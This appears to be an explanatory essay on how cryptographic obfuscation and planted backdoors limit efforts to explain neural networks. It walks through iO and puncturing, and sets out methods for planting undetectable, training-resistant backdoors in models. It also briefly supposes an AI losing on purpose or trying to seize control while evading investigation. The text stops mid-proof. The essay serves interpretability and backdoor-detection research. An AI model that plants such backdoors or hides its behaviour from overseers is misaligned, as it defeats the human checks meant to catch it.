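# Cryptographic obfuscation and hidden backdoors as obstacles to explaining neural network behaviour

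## What it would mean to explain everything a network does

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. A training procedure, usually some form of gradient descent, starts with random weights and repeatedly makes small changes to them that improve the network's score on example data. The trained network may write software or play chess better than its developers do, but training produces no documentation of how it works. The developers can read every weight and still not know what the network will do on an input they have not tried.

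Cryptographers have spent decades looking for ways to build programs that people can run but cannot understand, and some of their results suggest that studying a network's weights may not be enough to understand it. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, some programs resist every practical analysis that starts from the finished code. An attacker may also be able to plant a backdoor in a network that no computationally feasible test will detect. A backdoor is a change that makes the network misbehave on particular inputs, called triggers.

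These results bear directly on the work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021. Its mission is to align future machine learning systems with human interests, and it wants algorithms that can explain everything a trained network computes, well enough to predict behaviour that testers have never seen.

### Why testing is not enough

The behaviour that worries ARC most is rare. Suppose a developer has a model and a detector, a second program that returns 1 if the model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. To estimate the probability of a 1, the developer can run the model on random inputs and count how often the detector returns 1. That works well for common events, but an event that happens once in a billion inputs will probably not turn up until the developer has run about a billion of them.

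Knowing how the program works can greatly reduce the testing needed, as a toy case in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates. Say the detector returns 1 only when three statistically independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one in a million inputs. The probability of a catastrophe is then the product of the three probabilities, or 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results.

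All of the saved work comes from treating the program's three conditions as independent, so the estimate is accurate only to the extent that they are. If the conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million and the estimate would be too low by a factor of 10¹².

### An explanation that no person has to read

ARC expects the structure of real networks to be far too complicated for anyone to understand, so it has given up on human understanding as the goal. For ARC, an explanation is a description of the network's structure in some formal language. It may be as large as the network itself, and a person might find it as unreadable as the weights. ARC writes it as π and also calls it advice. An algorithm called an estimator takes the weights and π as input and returns a prediction, such as the network's average output or the probability of a catastrophe.

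Most interpretability researchers look for parts of a network that a person can name, such as a neuron that responds to curves in an image, and accept that the resulting picture will be partial. ARC, by contrast, wants a complete account, even if only a machine can use it. The *problem setup* for a contest that the AIcrowd platform runs with ARC draws a similar distinction between asking what neurons represent and predicting a network's behaviour from its mathematical properties without running it.

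A commenter on Christiano's 2026 post *Returning to ARC* asked, in effect, what use such an explanation would be if nobody could read it, taking a chess program as the example. A respondent speaking for ARC replied that the explanation should let someone predict how often the program wins from a given position, with less computation than playing the games out. It would not teach a person the rules of chess. If the program sometimes lost on purpose, the estimated chance of winning would drop in exactly those games, though no output would ever contain the words "not trying". Similarly, to detect an AI system trying to seize control, an overseer would ask for the probability that investigating some incident would reveal something horribly wrong, and would watch for a spike. The respondent acknowledged a gap in this approach, since a system might act in such a way that even an investigation would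 find nothing.

ARC presumes that a network's parts are unrelated, then corrects its estimate for each relation identified in the explanation. The conclusion can change if more structure is found, so the explanation is not a proof. ARC doesn't require a proof because a proof has to allow for every way the parts might interact, including ways that make no difference in practice, and these allowances add up until the guarantee is too loose to be useful.

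The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* works through an example small enough to follow by hand. A circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations. ARC scores an explanation of this behaviour by the number of bits needed to state it plus the bits of coincidence it leaves unexplained.

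- With no explanation at all, the result is like 256 coin flips that all came up heads, which is 256 bits of coincidence.
- The last gate is an OR, and an OR gate gives TRUE three times out of four on random inputs. Noticing this costs 1 bit and brings the total down to about 107.
- The bottom half of the circuit turns out to be the exact negation of the top half, gate by gate. Stating all of this takes 23 bits and leaves no coincidence over, because "this or its opposite" is always true.

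The last explanation is also a proof, but it didn't have to be. If the circuit had computed a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input by design, ARC would not expect any explanation to do better than treating the output as random. An explanation in this sense can be complete even if it treats much of the behaviour as random.

### Deducing and sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimate "mechanistic" when it comes from the structure of the program and not from extrapolation, but ARC has no full formal definition of the word. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, published by ARC, the physicist Mike Winer offers his own working rule that a mechanistic estimate should never assume unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

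How strict this rule is becomes clear from a small example. A program takes inputs of *n* bits, so there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the task is to estimate its average output. Someone runs it on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler answers that the average is 1. Now give the same hundred results to a mechanistic estimator whose explanation suggests an average of 0 and is otherwise uninformative. It counts a 1 for each of the hundred inputs it has checked and a 0 for each of the others, and so its answer is

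100 / 2ⁿ.

For inputs of 30 bits that is about one in ten million.

This looks unreasonable, and if the program does return 1 on every input, the sampler is right and the mechanistic estimator is about as wrong as it could be. ARC holds that a program that always returns 1 must do so for a reason, that a short explanation can state that reason, and that an estimator given the explanation would also answer 1. Until someone supplies the explanation, the hundred results establish only what the program does on those hundred inputs. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle (MSP), is that with a good enough explanation, a mechanistic estimate can always be at least as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation.

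The sampler's assumption is sound for an ordinary average over randomly drawn inputs, and statisticians can estimate its likely error. It fails for events too rare to be likely to appear in the sample, and for inputs of a different kind from those sampled. Both failures would help to hide misbehaviour in a model that behaves well whenever it is tested. That is why Winer applies the strict rule inside the network as well, so that a correlation between two neurons on a hundred samples does not count as evidence of a correlation in general. He does allow an estimator to choose at random which inputs to examine, and to sample from the outside world to learn, for example, how often people ask for help with homework. Training has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and may have optimised them to fool people, but the outside world has not been optimised in this way, except where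 attackers tamper with the data.

### Christiano's two bets

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano rests the plan on two bets, one of which is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He writes that in mathematics and physics, when an experiment such as simulating billiard balls or counting primes among random numbers disagreed with a simple analysis, people in essentially every case eventually improved the analysis until it roughly matched the result. Neural networks are the obvious exception so far. Anyone can measure how often a language model solves a certain kind of maths problem, but nobody can derive that rate from the weights. Christiano thinks networks differ from the older cases only in size, and that this bet is very likely to turn out to be right.

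The other bet is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians discovered and then explained thousands of patterns by hand. Gradient descent now discovers much more complicated behaviour, and the hope is that, set up properly, it can discover the explanations too. Christiano calls this much the riskier bet and gives it a less than even chance. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' labour obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, and making them work on real-world data. If the bets are wrong, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

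These are modest personal estimates by the organisation's head, in a post that also advertises jobs there. The historical argument seems weaker for the second bet than for the first, because it draws on patterns simple enough for a person to notice, and nobody had arranged the billiard balls to hide their behaviour.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) results so far concern randomly initialised networks that have not been trained. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* is about multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the plainest kind of layered network. For MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, it reports estimates that in some cases match the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage breaks down as networks get deeper, according to AIcrowd, and the method depends on the weights being random. ARC cannot yet fully explain even the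 simplest trained networks, according to the replies under *Returning to ARC*. The replies describe success on AlgZoo, a collection that includes a model with just 432 parameters, as a huge milestone still to come.

### Some terms from the theory of computation

Whether the second bet can pay off depends on what "hard to find" means, and here cryptography has a precise vocabulary.

An algorithm is *efficient* if its running time is bounded by a polynomial in the size *n* of its input, such as *n*² or *n*³. An algorithm that tries every possible *n*-bit string takes 2ⁿ steps, so it is not efficient. At *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, which is too many steps for a computer to carry out in practice.

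Someone with *black-box* access to a program can only choose inputs and look at outputs. With *white-box* access, they also have the code or, for a network, the architecture and all the weights. Sampling needs only black-box access, while ARC's estimators need white-box access. Even with white-box access, there can be facts about a network's behaviour that no efficient algorithm can find, although the weights determine everything the network does.

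The basic example is a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Given *f*(*x*) for a random *x*, every efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding any input that *f* maps to the same value. "Negligible" means that the chance shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the length of *x*. The usual candidate is multiplication of two large primes. Multiplying them is fast, but no efficient method is known for recovering them from the product on an ordinary computer. The function's code is public, so white-box access does not help. Cryptographers assume that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

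Two sources of data are *computationally indistinguishable* if no efficient algorithm can tell which of them a sample came from with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. The sources may still be very different. For example, a pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed, perhaps 128 bits, into a million bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from truly random ones. Yet it can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and with unlimited time one could check whether a string is among them by trying every seed.

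### Three questions in place of one

The generator and its seed are an excellent explanation of that million-bit string. Whoever produced the string can write them on a single sheet of paper, but someone who has only the string will never find them. Asking whether a network can be explained therefore means asking both whether an explanation exists, which is Christiano's first bet, and whether anyone can find it efficiently, which is his second. The answer to the second question may depend on whether they start from the finished weights or saw how the weights were produced.

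An explanation, even once found, may not reveal the behaviour people fear. If a network takes 100-bit inputs and misbehaves on exactly one of them, its average output differs from a harmless network's by about one part in 2¹⁰⁰, so an explanation can account for the average very accurately without covering that input. Someone also has to specify what to look for. A commenter under *Returning to ARC* objected that the weights determine which computation takes place but not which outcomes people would find acceptable. ARC's methods take that specification as given, in the form of a detector or a well-posed question.

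Obfuscation could make an explanation hard to find. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe in indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), a way to rewrite programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally large programs that compute the same function. A network with a planted backdoor can also match a clean one on every input that anyone is likely to try, so an explanation may correctly predict all of this ordinary behaviour and still leave out the trigger.

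## What program obfuscation can hide

Software companies have long scrambled their code to stop customers from altering it, but other programmers regularly undo the scrambling. Cryptographers want a stronger obfuscator, one that turns a program into a version that behaves identically but that no efficient algorithm can decipher. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman wanted such a "one-way compiler" in the 1976 paper that introduced public-key cryptography. They proposed publishing a scrambled encryption program with a secret key inside it, so that anyone could encrypt messages but only the key's owner could decrypt them.

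What obfuscation can hide depends on the definition of "make sense of". The most natural definition proved impossible to satisfy, and cryptographers have spent about twenty years working on a weaker one.

### The virtual black box

Ideally, the code of an obfuscated program would be no more use to anyone than black-box access. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a paper they first presented in 2001, call this a "virtual black box". Their obfuscator *O* turns a circuit *C* into a circuit *O*(*C*) that computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger. The security condition is that for every efficient algorithm *A* that reads the obfuscated code, there is an efficient simulator *S* that can only query *C*, such that

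|Pr[*A*(*O*(*C*)) = 1] − Pr[*S*ᶜ = 1]| is negligible in the size of *C*.

The superscript means that *S* has black-box access to *C*. Whatever yes-or-no question *A* tries to answer from the code, *S* must answer about as well without seeing the code.

Restricting *A*'s output to a single bit makes the condition as weak as possible. If *A* could output anything, it could output *O*(*C*), a working copy of the program, and for many programs nobody could produce a working copy from queries alone. Barak and colleagues wanted to show that even the one-bit version is impossible to achieve.

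### A program that gives itself away

Their proof is easiest to follow with two programs. Pick two random strings of *k* bits, α and β.

- The secret program *C* returns β on the input α, and a string of *k* zeros on every other input.
- The tester *D* takes a program as its input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

Someone with only black-box access to the two programs learns almost nothing. Each query to *C* returns zeros unless the query is α, which has a chance of 2⁻ᵏ. They can also write programs and submit them to *D*, but *D* returns 0 unless the submitted program turns α into β, and the chance of that is again 2⁻ᵏ. For *k* = 100, they could query for a lifetime without finding out whether *C* contains a secret or is a program *Z* that always returns zeros.

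Someone who has the code of both programs can tell whether the first is *C* or *Z* by running *D* on it. *D* returns 1 for *C* and 0 for *Z*, except in the very unlikely case that β is all zeros. This works however thoroughly the two programs are obfuscated, because the obfuscated *C* must still return β on α, which is all *D* checks.

To get a single program that no obfuscator can protect, Barak and colleagues combine *C* and *D* using an extra input bit. The combined program behaves like *C* when the bit is 0 and like *D* when it is 1. An attacker fixes the bit each way in turn and runs one half on the other. This can fail for circuits, because they accept inputs of a fixed length and an obfuscated circuit may be too long to fit into its own input. Barak and colleagues therefore use pseudorandom functions to build a modified tester that lets an attacker check a circuit too large to submit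 whole. This tester requires one-way functions to exist, but an efficient virtual black-box obfuscator would itself provide them, so the proof that no such obfuscator exists needs no unproved assumption.

A stronger result holds if one-way functions exist. For some family of programs, anyone with a program that computes the same function can efficiently reconstruct the exact source code of the original, but someone with only black-box access cannot learn even one particular bit of it. An obfuscator cannot hide this code even if it has unlimited time or is allowed occasional errors.

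As the authors say, these programs are somewhat contrived. The proof rules out a method that works on every program, but it doesn't show that an ordinary program has to leak anything. The proof works because code can be used as input to a computation, and so can a neural network's weights.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed weaker goals that their proof leaves alone. One of them, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), became the standard. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, define it as an efficient randomised algorithm *iO* with two properties:

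- For every circuit *C* and every input *x*, the obfuscated circuit returns *C*(*x*).
- If *C*₀ and *C*₁ have the same size and *C*₀(*x*) = *C*₁(*x*) for every input *x*, then *iO*(*C*₀) and *iO*(*C*₁) are computationally indistinguishable.

Suppose one circuit computes (*a* + *b*)² and another computes *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*², with idle gates added to the smaller one so that both are the same size. After obfuscation, no efficient algorithm can tell which formula the programmer used.

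The attack with the tester does not apply to this definition. It distinguishes *C* from *Z*, but these programs return different results on α, so the definition does not require their obfuscated versions to look alike. The programs with recoverable source code do not contradict the definition either. An attacker would recover the same source code from two circuits that compute the same function, so it would not help tell them apart.

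iO exists if running time is unlimited. As Asharov, Rosen and Segev (2016) explain in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation Does Not Reduce to Structured Languages*, an obfuscator could go through all circuits in a fixed order and output the first one that computes the same function as its input, so equivalent circuits would give identical outputs. It is an open question whether iO can be achieved efficiently.

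Cryptographers also call iO "best-possible obfuscation" because it hides as much as any other method could. Let *P* be a program, and let *Q* be the most thoroughly scrambled equivalent of *P* that anyone could write. If *P* is padded with idle gates until it is as large as *Q*, then *iO*(*P*) and *iO*(*Q*) are indistinguishable by definition, so *iO*(*P*) reveals no more than *iO*(*Q*). Anyone who has *Q* can run the obfuscator on it to get *iO*(*Q*), so *iO*(*P*) also reveals no more than *Q* itself.

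Even the best possible obfuscation may hide little. If P = NP, an obfuscator can efficiently find the first equivalent circuit, so iO exists, but one-way functions do not, and hardly any cryptography is possible. Cryptographers therefore usually combine iO with a further assumption, most often that one-way functions exist.

By definition, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) hides only the differences between programs that compute the same function. It does not hide a secret that someone can work out from the function itself. It also does not automatically guarantee that a password in the code stays hidden. Anyone relying on iO for this has to prove it for the particular program, typically by comparing it with a program that does not contain the password. A clean network and a backdoored one return different outputs on the trigger, so iO alone does not guarantee that they look alike.

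### Changing one value without anyone noticing

In 2014, Amit Sahai and Brent Waters overcame this limit by combining iO with a puncturable pseudorandom function. Their technique can make obfuscated programs indistinguishable even though the programs differ on some input.

A pseudorandom function *F* takes a secret key *K* and an input *x* and returns a value *F*(*K*, *x*). Without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell the values from random ones. Puncturing the key at a chosen input produces a new key that gives the correct value at every other input. The correct value at the chosen input still looks random to someone who holds the punctured key.

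For inputs of three bits, one can follow the standard construction by hand. It uses a pseudorandom generator *G* that stretches a 128-bit seed to 256 bits, which are then cut into a left half and a right half. To find the value at 101, start from *K* and read the input bit by bit, taking the left half for a 0 and the right half for a 1:

- the right half of *G*(*K*) is a new seed, *s*₁
- the left half of *G*(*s*₁) is *s*₁₀
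- the right half of *G*(*s*₁₀) is *s*₁₀₁, which is the value of the function at 101.

The other inputs work the same way, so the eight values are the leaves of a tree with *K* at its root. Puncturing the key at 101 means discarding *K* and keeping only the three seeds that branch off the path to 101.

| Seed kept | Inputs whose values it still gives |
|---|---|
| *s*₀ | 000, 001, 010, 011 |
| *s*₁₁ | 110, 111 |
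| *s*₁₀₀ | 100 |

That accounts for seven of the eight inputs. The value at 101 looks random because *K* is gone, so nobody can efficiently tell *s*₀ and *s*₁ from two fresh random strings. Since *s*₁ looks random and is not among the seeds kept, *s*₁₀ and *s*₁₁ also look random, and after one more step so do *s*₁₀₀ and *s*₁₀₁. With 100-bit inputs, the punctured key would consist of 100 seeds, although the function has 2¹⁰⁰ values.

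Now take a program *P* that contains *K* and returns *F*(*K*, *x*), and change it in two steps.

1. Swap *K* for the key punctured at 101, and store the missing value *v* = *F*(*K*, 101) separately, to be returned on input 101. The new program computes exactly the same function as *P*. If the two have equal size, iO makes their obfuscated versions indistinguishable.
2. Replace *v* with a random string *r*. The program now contains only the punctured key, and nobody with that key can efficiently tell *v* from *r*.

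The resulting program is *P*′. No efficient algorithm can tell *iO*(*P*) from *iO*(*P*′), although the programs return different values on 101. An observer who runs either program on 101 sees a random-looking string. To check whether that string is the value *P* returns, they would need *K*, which *P*′ no longer contains and which they cannot extract from *iO*(*P*).

With longer inputs, the technique also hides which input is affected. Suppose the programmer changes the program's behaviour on one random 100-bit input, and some efficient algorithm could find that input from *iO*(*P*′). The algorithm could only guess the input when run on *iO*(*P*), which doesn't contain the change, and its chance of being right would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰. It would therefore tell the two obfuscated programs apart, which is impossible. An attacker can adapt this idea to hide a backdoor's trigger from a defender.

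Sahai and Waters used puncturing to carry out Diffie and Hellman's old plan of using an obfuscated encryption program as the public key, assuming only iO and one-way functions. The technique depends on the function's values looking random. If *P* returned 0 everywhere and *P*′ returned 1 on the altered input, anyone who knew which input to try could tell the two programs apart.

### Does efficient iO exist?

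Nobody has proved unconditionally that indistinguishability obfuscation exists. Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed the first efficient candidate for general circuits in 2013, and dozens of papers followed. According to Jain and colleagues, until 2020 every construction relied on a new hardness assumption that its designers introduced specifically to prove it secure, and other cryptographers broke several of those assumptions.

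Jain and colleagues proved that indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists if four assumptions hold, all of which cryptographers had introduced for other purposes and studied for years.

- Learning with errors (LWE): take many linear equations in some secret numbers and add a small error to each right-hand side. No efficient algorithm can tell the results from random numbers.
- Learning parity with noise (LPN), over large fields: the same, except that most of the equations are exact and a few are off by arbitrary amounts.
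- A very simple pseudorandom generator: each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits, yet the output is polynomially longer than the seed.
- SXDH, an assumption about pairs of algebraic groups linked by a "bilinear map": in either group, someone who sees *g*ˣ and *g*ʸ cannot tell *g*ˣʸ from a random element.

The theorem needs these to hold even against attackers whose running time grows almost exponentially.

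Earlier work had reduced the problem to one missing component, a pseudorandom generator with a partly public seed, whose output is a quadratic function of the private part. The new idea was to build this generator with LPN. The construction takes a seed σ for the simple generator and publishes it in masked form as *b* = *sA* + *e* + σ, where the matrix *A* is public, *s* is secret and the error *e* is almost all zeros. Then *b* − *sA* agrees with σ in nearly every position. Running the simple generator on this slightly wrong seed gives nearly every output bit correctly, since each bit depends on so few positions, and a compact correction fixes the others.

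The conference version, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2021), uses DLIN, a similar assumption, instead of SXDH. Their 2022 follow-up does not use LWE.

Efficient iO also seems hard to refute. One approach would be to show that iO makes some problem hard, and then solve that problem efficiently. The likeliest targets are problems in NP ∩ coNP, where both a "yes" and a "no" have short checkable proofs, such as factoring stated as a yes-or-no question. But Asharov and colleagues proved that the techniques behind the vast majority of results about iO cannot yield a hard problem of this kind from iO and one-way functions.

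A large quantum computer would break the assumptions about bilinear groups, so researchers have tried to build iO from lattice problems alone. These problems concern regular grids of points in many dimensions, and they include LWE, which so far seems to resist quantum attack. Lattice-based candidates have a much worse record than those that use bilinear groups. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) write that all current ones rely on new, non-standard assumptions, many of them already broken. They ask whether, given LWE alone, obfuscating every program could be reduced to obfuscating pseudorandom functions. Hsieh, Jain and Lin, in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption*, offer a replacement for candidates that failed because they published LWE samples along with extra hints, but it also needs a new assumption.

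On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released papers describing a quantum algorithm that unreleased Claude models had found for certain structured lattice problems. Structured lattices have extra regularity that makes cryptography faster. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than any polynomial but far faster than exponential. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, likewise describes generic LWE as "apparently still standing". The 2020 construction uses generic LWE, so this attack does not weaken it. Any lattice candidate for iO that relied on structured lattices for speed would look less safe.

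Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic prompted warnings from the US National Security Agency in early December, and that Google and Mozilla then announced a move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. The bilinear groups used in the SXDH assumption also come from elliptic curves, though of a special kind. Outsiders cannot tell whether the findings affect SXDH until they are public.

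None of these constructions is usable. *Obfuscation* (2026), an overview on the website of Ethereum blockchain co-founder Vitalik Buterin, says that the best-supported constructions have a running time above λ¹⁰, where λ measures the level of security and is usually 100 or more. The running time is therefore usually at least 10²⁰, and the sequel, *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), says that running one would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. The sequel also describes Diamond iO, a faster design that rests on bolder and less tested assumptions and is still infeasible. A third approach, local mixing, makes a circuit reversible and then repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with equivalent ones. *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026) calls it "a wild and risky bet" because no proof ties its security to a well-studied problem.

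For now, nobody can hide a backdoor in a real network with provably secure iO, so the obstacle for ARC is theoretical. An algorithm that could efficiently explain every program from its finished code would also have to explain obfuscated programs, because λ¹⁰ is still a polynomial.

### From circuits to networks

All of this concerns Boolean circuits, but anyone can rewrite a circuit as a neural network. A common type of neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If 0 stands for false and 1 for true, one or two of these neurons can compute each gate.

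| Gate | Neurons |
|---|---|
| NOT *x* | max(0, 1 − *x*) |
| *x* AND *y* | max(0, *x* + *y* − 1) |
| *x* OR *y* | *u* = max(0, 1 − *x* − *y*), then max(0, 1 − *u*) |

The AND neuron outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 if *x* and *y* are both 1, and 0 if either is 0. Gates that depend on earlier gates go into later layers. When a value has to skip a layer, an extra neuron passes it along unchanged. The network gives the same output as the circuit on every true-or-false input, and its size is polynomial in the size of the circuit.

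A programmer can obfuscate a circuit and then translate it, gate by gate, into the weights of a neural network. The translation is quick and involves no secrets, so it cannot make the obfuscated program easier to understand. If an efficient algorithm could find the altered input of *P*′ from the weights, anyone with the obfuscated circuit could translate it, run the algorithm and find the input too. No such algorithm exists if iO and one-way functions exist.

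Cryptography does not need especially deep networks either. Barak and colleagues show that, if factoring is hard, their unobfuscatable programs can be threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers. A threshold gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1, much like a neuron that is either on or off. The pseudorandom functions they use also fit into such circuits.

If iO exists, some settings of a network's weights are therefore obfuscated programs. A person would produce such a setting by writing a program, obfuscating it and translating the result into weights. Gradient descent works quite differently, and the existence of these settings is not evidence that it ever reaches one.

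## Backdoors that no efficient test of the finished model can find

An attacker can hide a backdoor in a network without obfuscating the whole network. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this without iO, using older and better-tested cryptography. In one construction, the attacker runs a standard training algorithm on the customer's unaltered data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses.

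In the running example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company may have built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few harmless-looking details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and may sell this service to applicants. The bank has the model and wants to know whether it contains such a backdoor.

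### What "undetectable" means

Formally, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. The first trains a model *h*′ and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to turn an input *x* into a trigger *x*′, which may differ from *x* by at most a small fixed amount. If the model sorts inputs into two classes, +1 and −1, the trigger must satisfy *h*′(*x*′) = −*h*′(*x*), so whoever holds the key can reverse the model's decision on any input.

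A backdoor is undetectable if, whatever the training data, no efficient test can distinguish models trained with the backdoor from models trained honestly. Because training uses randomness, the definition compares the distributions of models that the two training algorithms produce. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for tests that can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for tests that can inspect the model's architecture and weights.

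The definition implies that a backdoored model must be about as accurate as a clean one, and that triggers must be vanishingly rare among ordinary inputs, because a tester can easily measure accuracy. It also defines "undetectable" relative to a particular honest training algorithm, so a backdoor that is undetectable among the models from one algorithm may be detectable among those from another.

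### Triggers that nobody can forge

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a crude backdoor that works like a password. The model splits the input's coordinates into *n* groups, computes one bit from each, and misbehaves if the *n* bits match a secret string. An ordinary input matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the attacker can make any input match by changing at most *n* coordinates. But anyone with the code can read the secret string, and someone who collects enough inputs that trigger the backdoor can work it out.

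Digital signatures solve the second problem and part of the first. A signer uses a secret signing key to sign any message, and publishes a matching verification key that anyone can use to check the signature. Without the signing key, no efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature for a new message, even when given signatures for many other messages it selects. Signature schemes with this property exist if one-way functions exist.

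The attacker treats each input as three parts: the main content *w*, a single bit *y*, and a block σ with room for a signature. Given any clean model *h*, the backdoored model is

*h*′(*w*, *y*, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature of (*w*, *y*), and *h*(*w*, *y*, σ) otherwise.

To get the output they want, the attacker sets *y*, signs (*w*, *y*) and writes the signature into σ.

If an efficient tester could tell *h*′ from *h* by querying, a forger could use it to forge signatures. The two models agree on every input without a valid signature, so the tester can only succeed by submitting an input that has one. The forger would take a stranger's verification key, build *h*′ with it (which doesn't require the signing key), run the tester, and check each of its queries until one contained a valid signature. The security of the signature scheme rules out such a forgery.

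This theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, and it covers every training procedure and every type of model, as long as the input has room for a signature. However, it guarantees only black-box undetectability, so someone who reads the weights may recognise the part that checks signatures. They could then check whether any given input is a trigger, but they could not produce one, because the weights contain only the verification key. The backdoor is also *non-replicable*, meaning that seeing many triggers does not help anyone make new ones.

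Goldwasser and colleagues show how an attacker can prevent the bank from removing the backdoor through further training. The attacker puts three copies of the network side by side and uses their majority vote as the output. Gradient descent measures how the score responds to a slight change in each weight while the others stay fixed. A change in one weight can affect only one copy, and the other two outvote it, so every gradient is zero and further training changes nothing. Again, this works only on a customer who doesn't look inside the network, since three identical copies are easy to spot.

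### A backdoor in the random numbers

The white-box results cover a much narrower class of models. The main one concerns Random Fourier Features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. It uses a network with one hidden layer, in which neuron *i* computes

cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)).

The vector *g*ᵢ comes from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and the number *b*ᵢ is also random. Both stay fixed during training, which sets only the output weights. The predicted class is the sign of the weighted sum of the cosines.

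The attacker picks a secret vector ω and draws each *g*ᵢ from a different distribution, one that looks Gaussian but in which *g*ᵢ · ω is always extremely close to a whole number plus one half. Cryptographers call these distributions "Gaussian pancakes", because the vectors lie in thin parallel slices. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds ω to the input. This shifts the angle inside every cosine by an odd multiple of π, and

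cos(θ + π) = −cos θ.

Every neuron's output changes sign, so the weighted sum does too, regardless of the output weights learned in training. For example, if two neurons output 0.8 and −0.3 and their weights are 1 and 2, the sum is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and after adding ω it is −0.2. Since the values are only approximately half-integers, the proof assumes that the sum is never too close to zero on valid inputs.

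Anyone who could tell a backdoored model from a clean one could also tell pancake vectors from Gaussian ones. Given a batch of vectors of one kind or the other, they could use them as the *g*ᵢ, carry out the rest of the honest training algorithm, and test the resulting model. That model is exactly a clean one if the vectors are Gaussian and exactly a backdoored one if they come from pancakes. Joan Bruna and colleagues showed in 2021 that a closely related task, continuous learning with errors, is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices. The theorem assumes that at least one of two standard lattice problems of this kind has no efficient quantum algorithm. Anthropic's quantum algorithm for structured lattices does not break this assumption.

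The guarantee holds even if the tester also has the training data and all the random numbers. The company could prove to the bank that it ran the right algorithm on the right data, and the backdoor could still be there. To rule this out, the bank would also need to control the randomness, for instance by supplying the random numbers itself. Goldwasser and colleagues think this could work for a customer who is only buying computing power, but would be much harder for one who relies on the company's expertise to design the training.

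This backdoor has a weakness that the signature version lacks. Anyone who sees both an input and its triggered version can subtract one from the other to get ω, and can use it to reverse the model's decision on any input.

A second white-box construction uses a hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output their total input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Their weights are random and fixed, and the model compares their average output with a threshold. Training sets only the threshold. The attacker draws the weights so that they vary slightly more along a secret direction *s*. Adding a multiple of *s* to the input spreads the totals more widely around zero. Negative totals still produce 0 while positive totals get larger, so the average output rises past the threshold. The attacker can push decisions only towards the positive class.

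The proof that this backdoor is undetectable assumes the planted clique conjecture, which is that no efficient algorithm can tell a random graph of *n* points from one in which somebody has secretly linked all the members of a group much smaller than √*n* to one another. This is weaker support than the lattice problems provide, because known algorithms find such groups in quasi-polynomial time. The paper also only sketches the proof.

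Neither construction matches normal training, in which gradient descent also adjusts the hidden layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the initial weights could survive such training.

### Any network, if honest developers obfuscate too

Goldwasser and colleagues judged the guarantee of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) too weak to hide the signature checker, because a backdoored model does not compute the same function as a clean one. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) got around this problem in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* by using a pseudorandom generator *G* that doubles the length of its seed.

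Let *C* be the trained model, rewritten as a circuit. The attacker picks a secret seed *s* of λ bits, stores the string *G*(*s*) in the circuit, and adds a test. If *G* applied to a certain part of the input equals *G*(*s*), the modified circuit gives the attacker's chosen output. The proof that nobody can tell the modified circuit from *C* after obfuscation has two steps.

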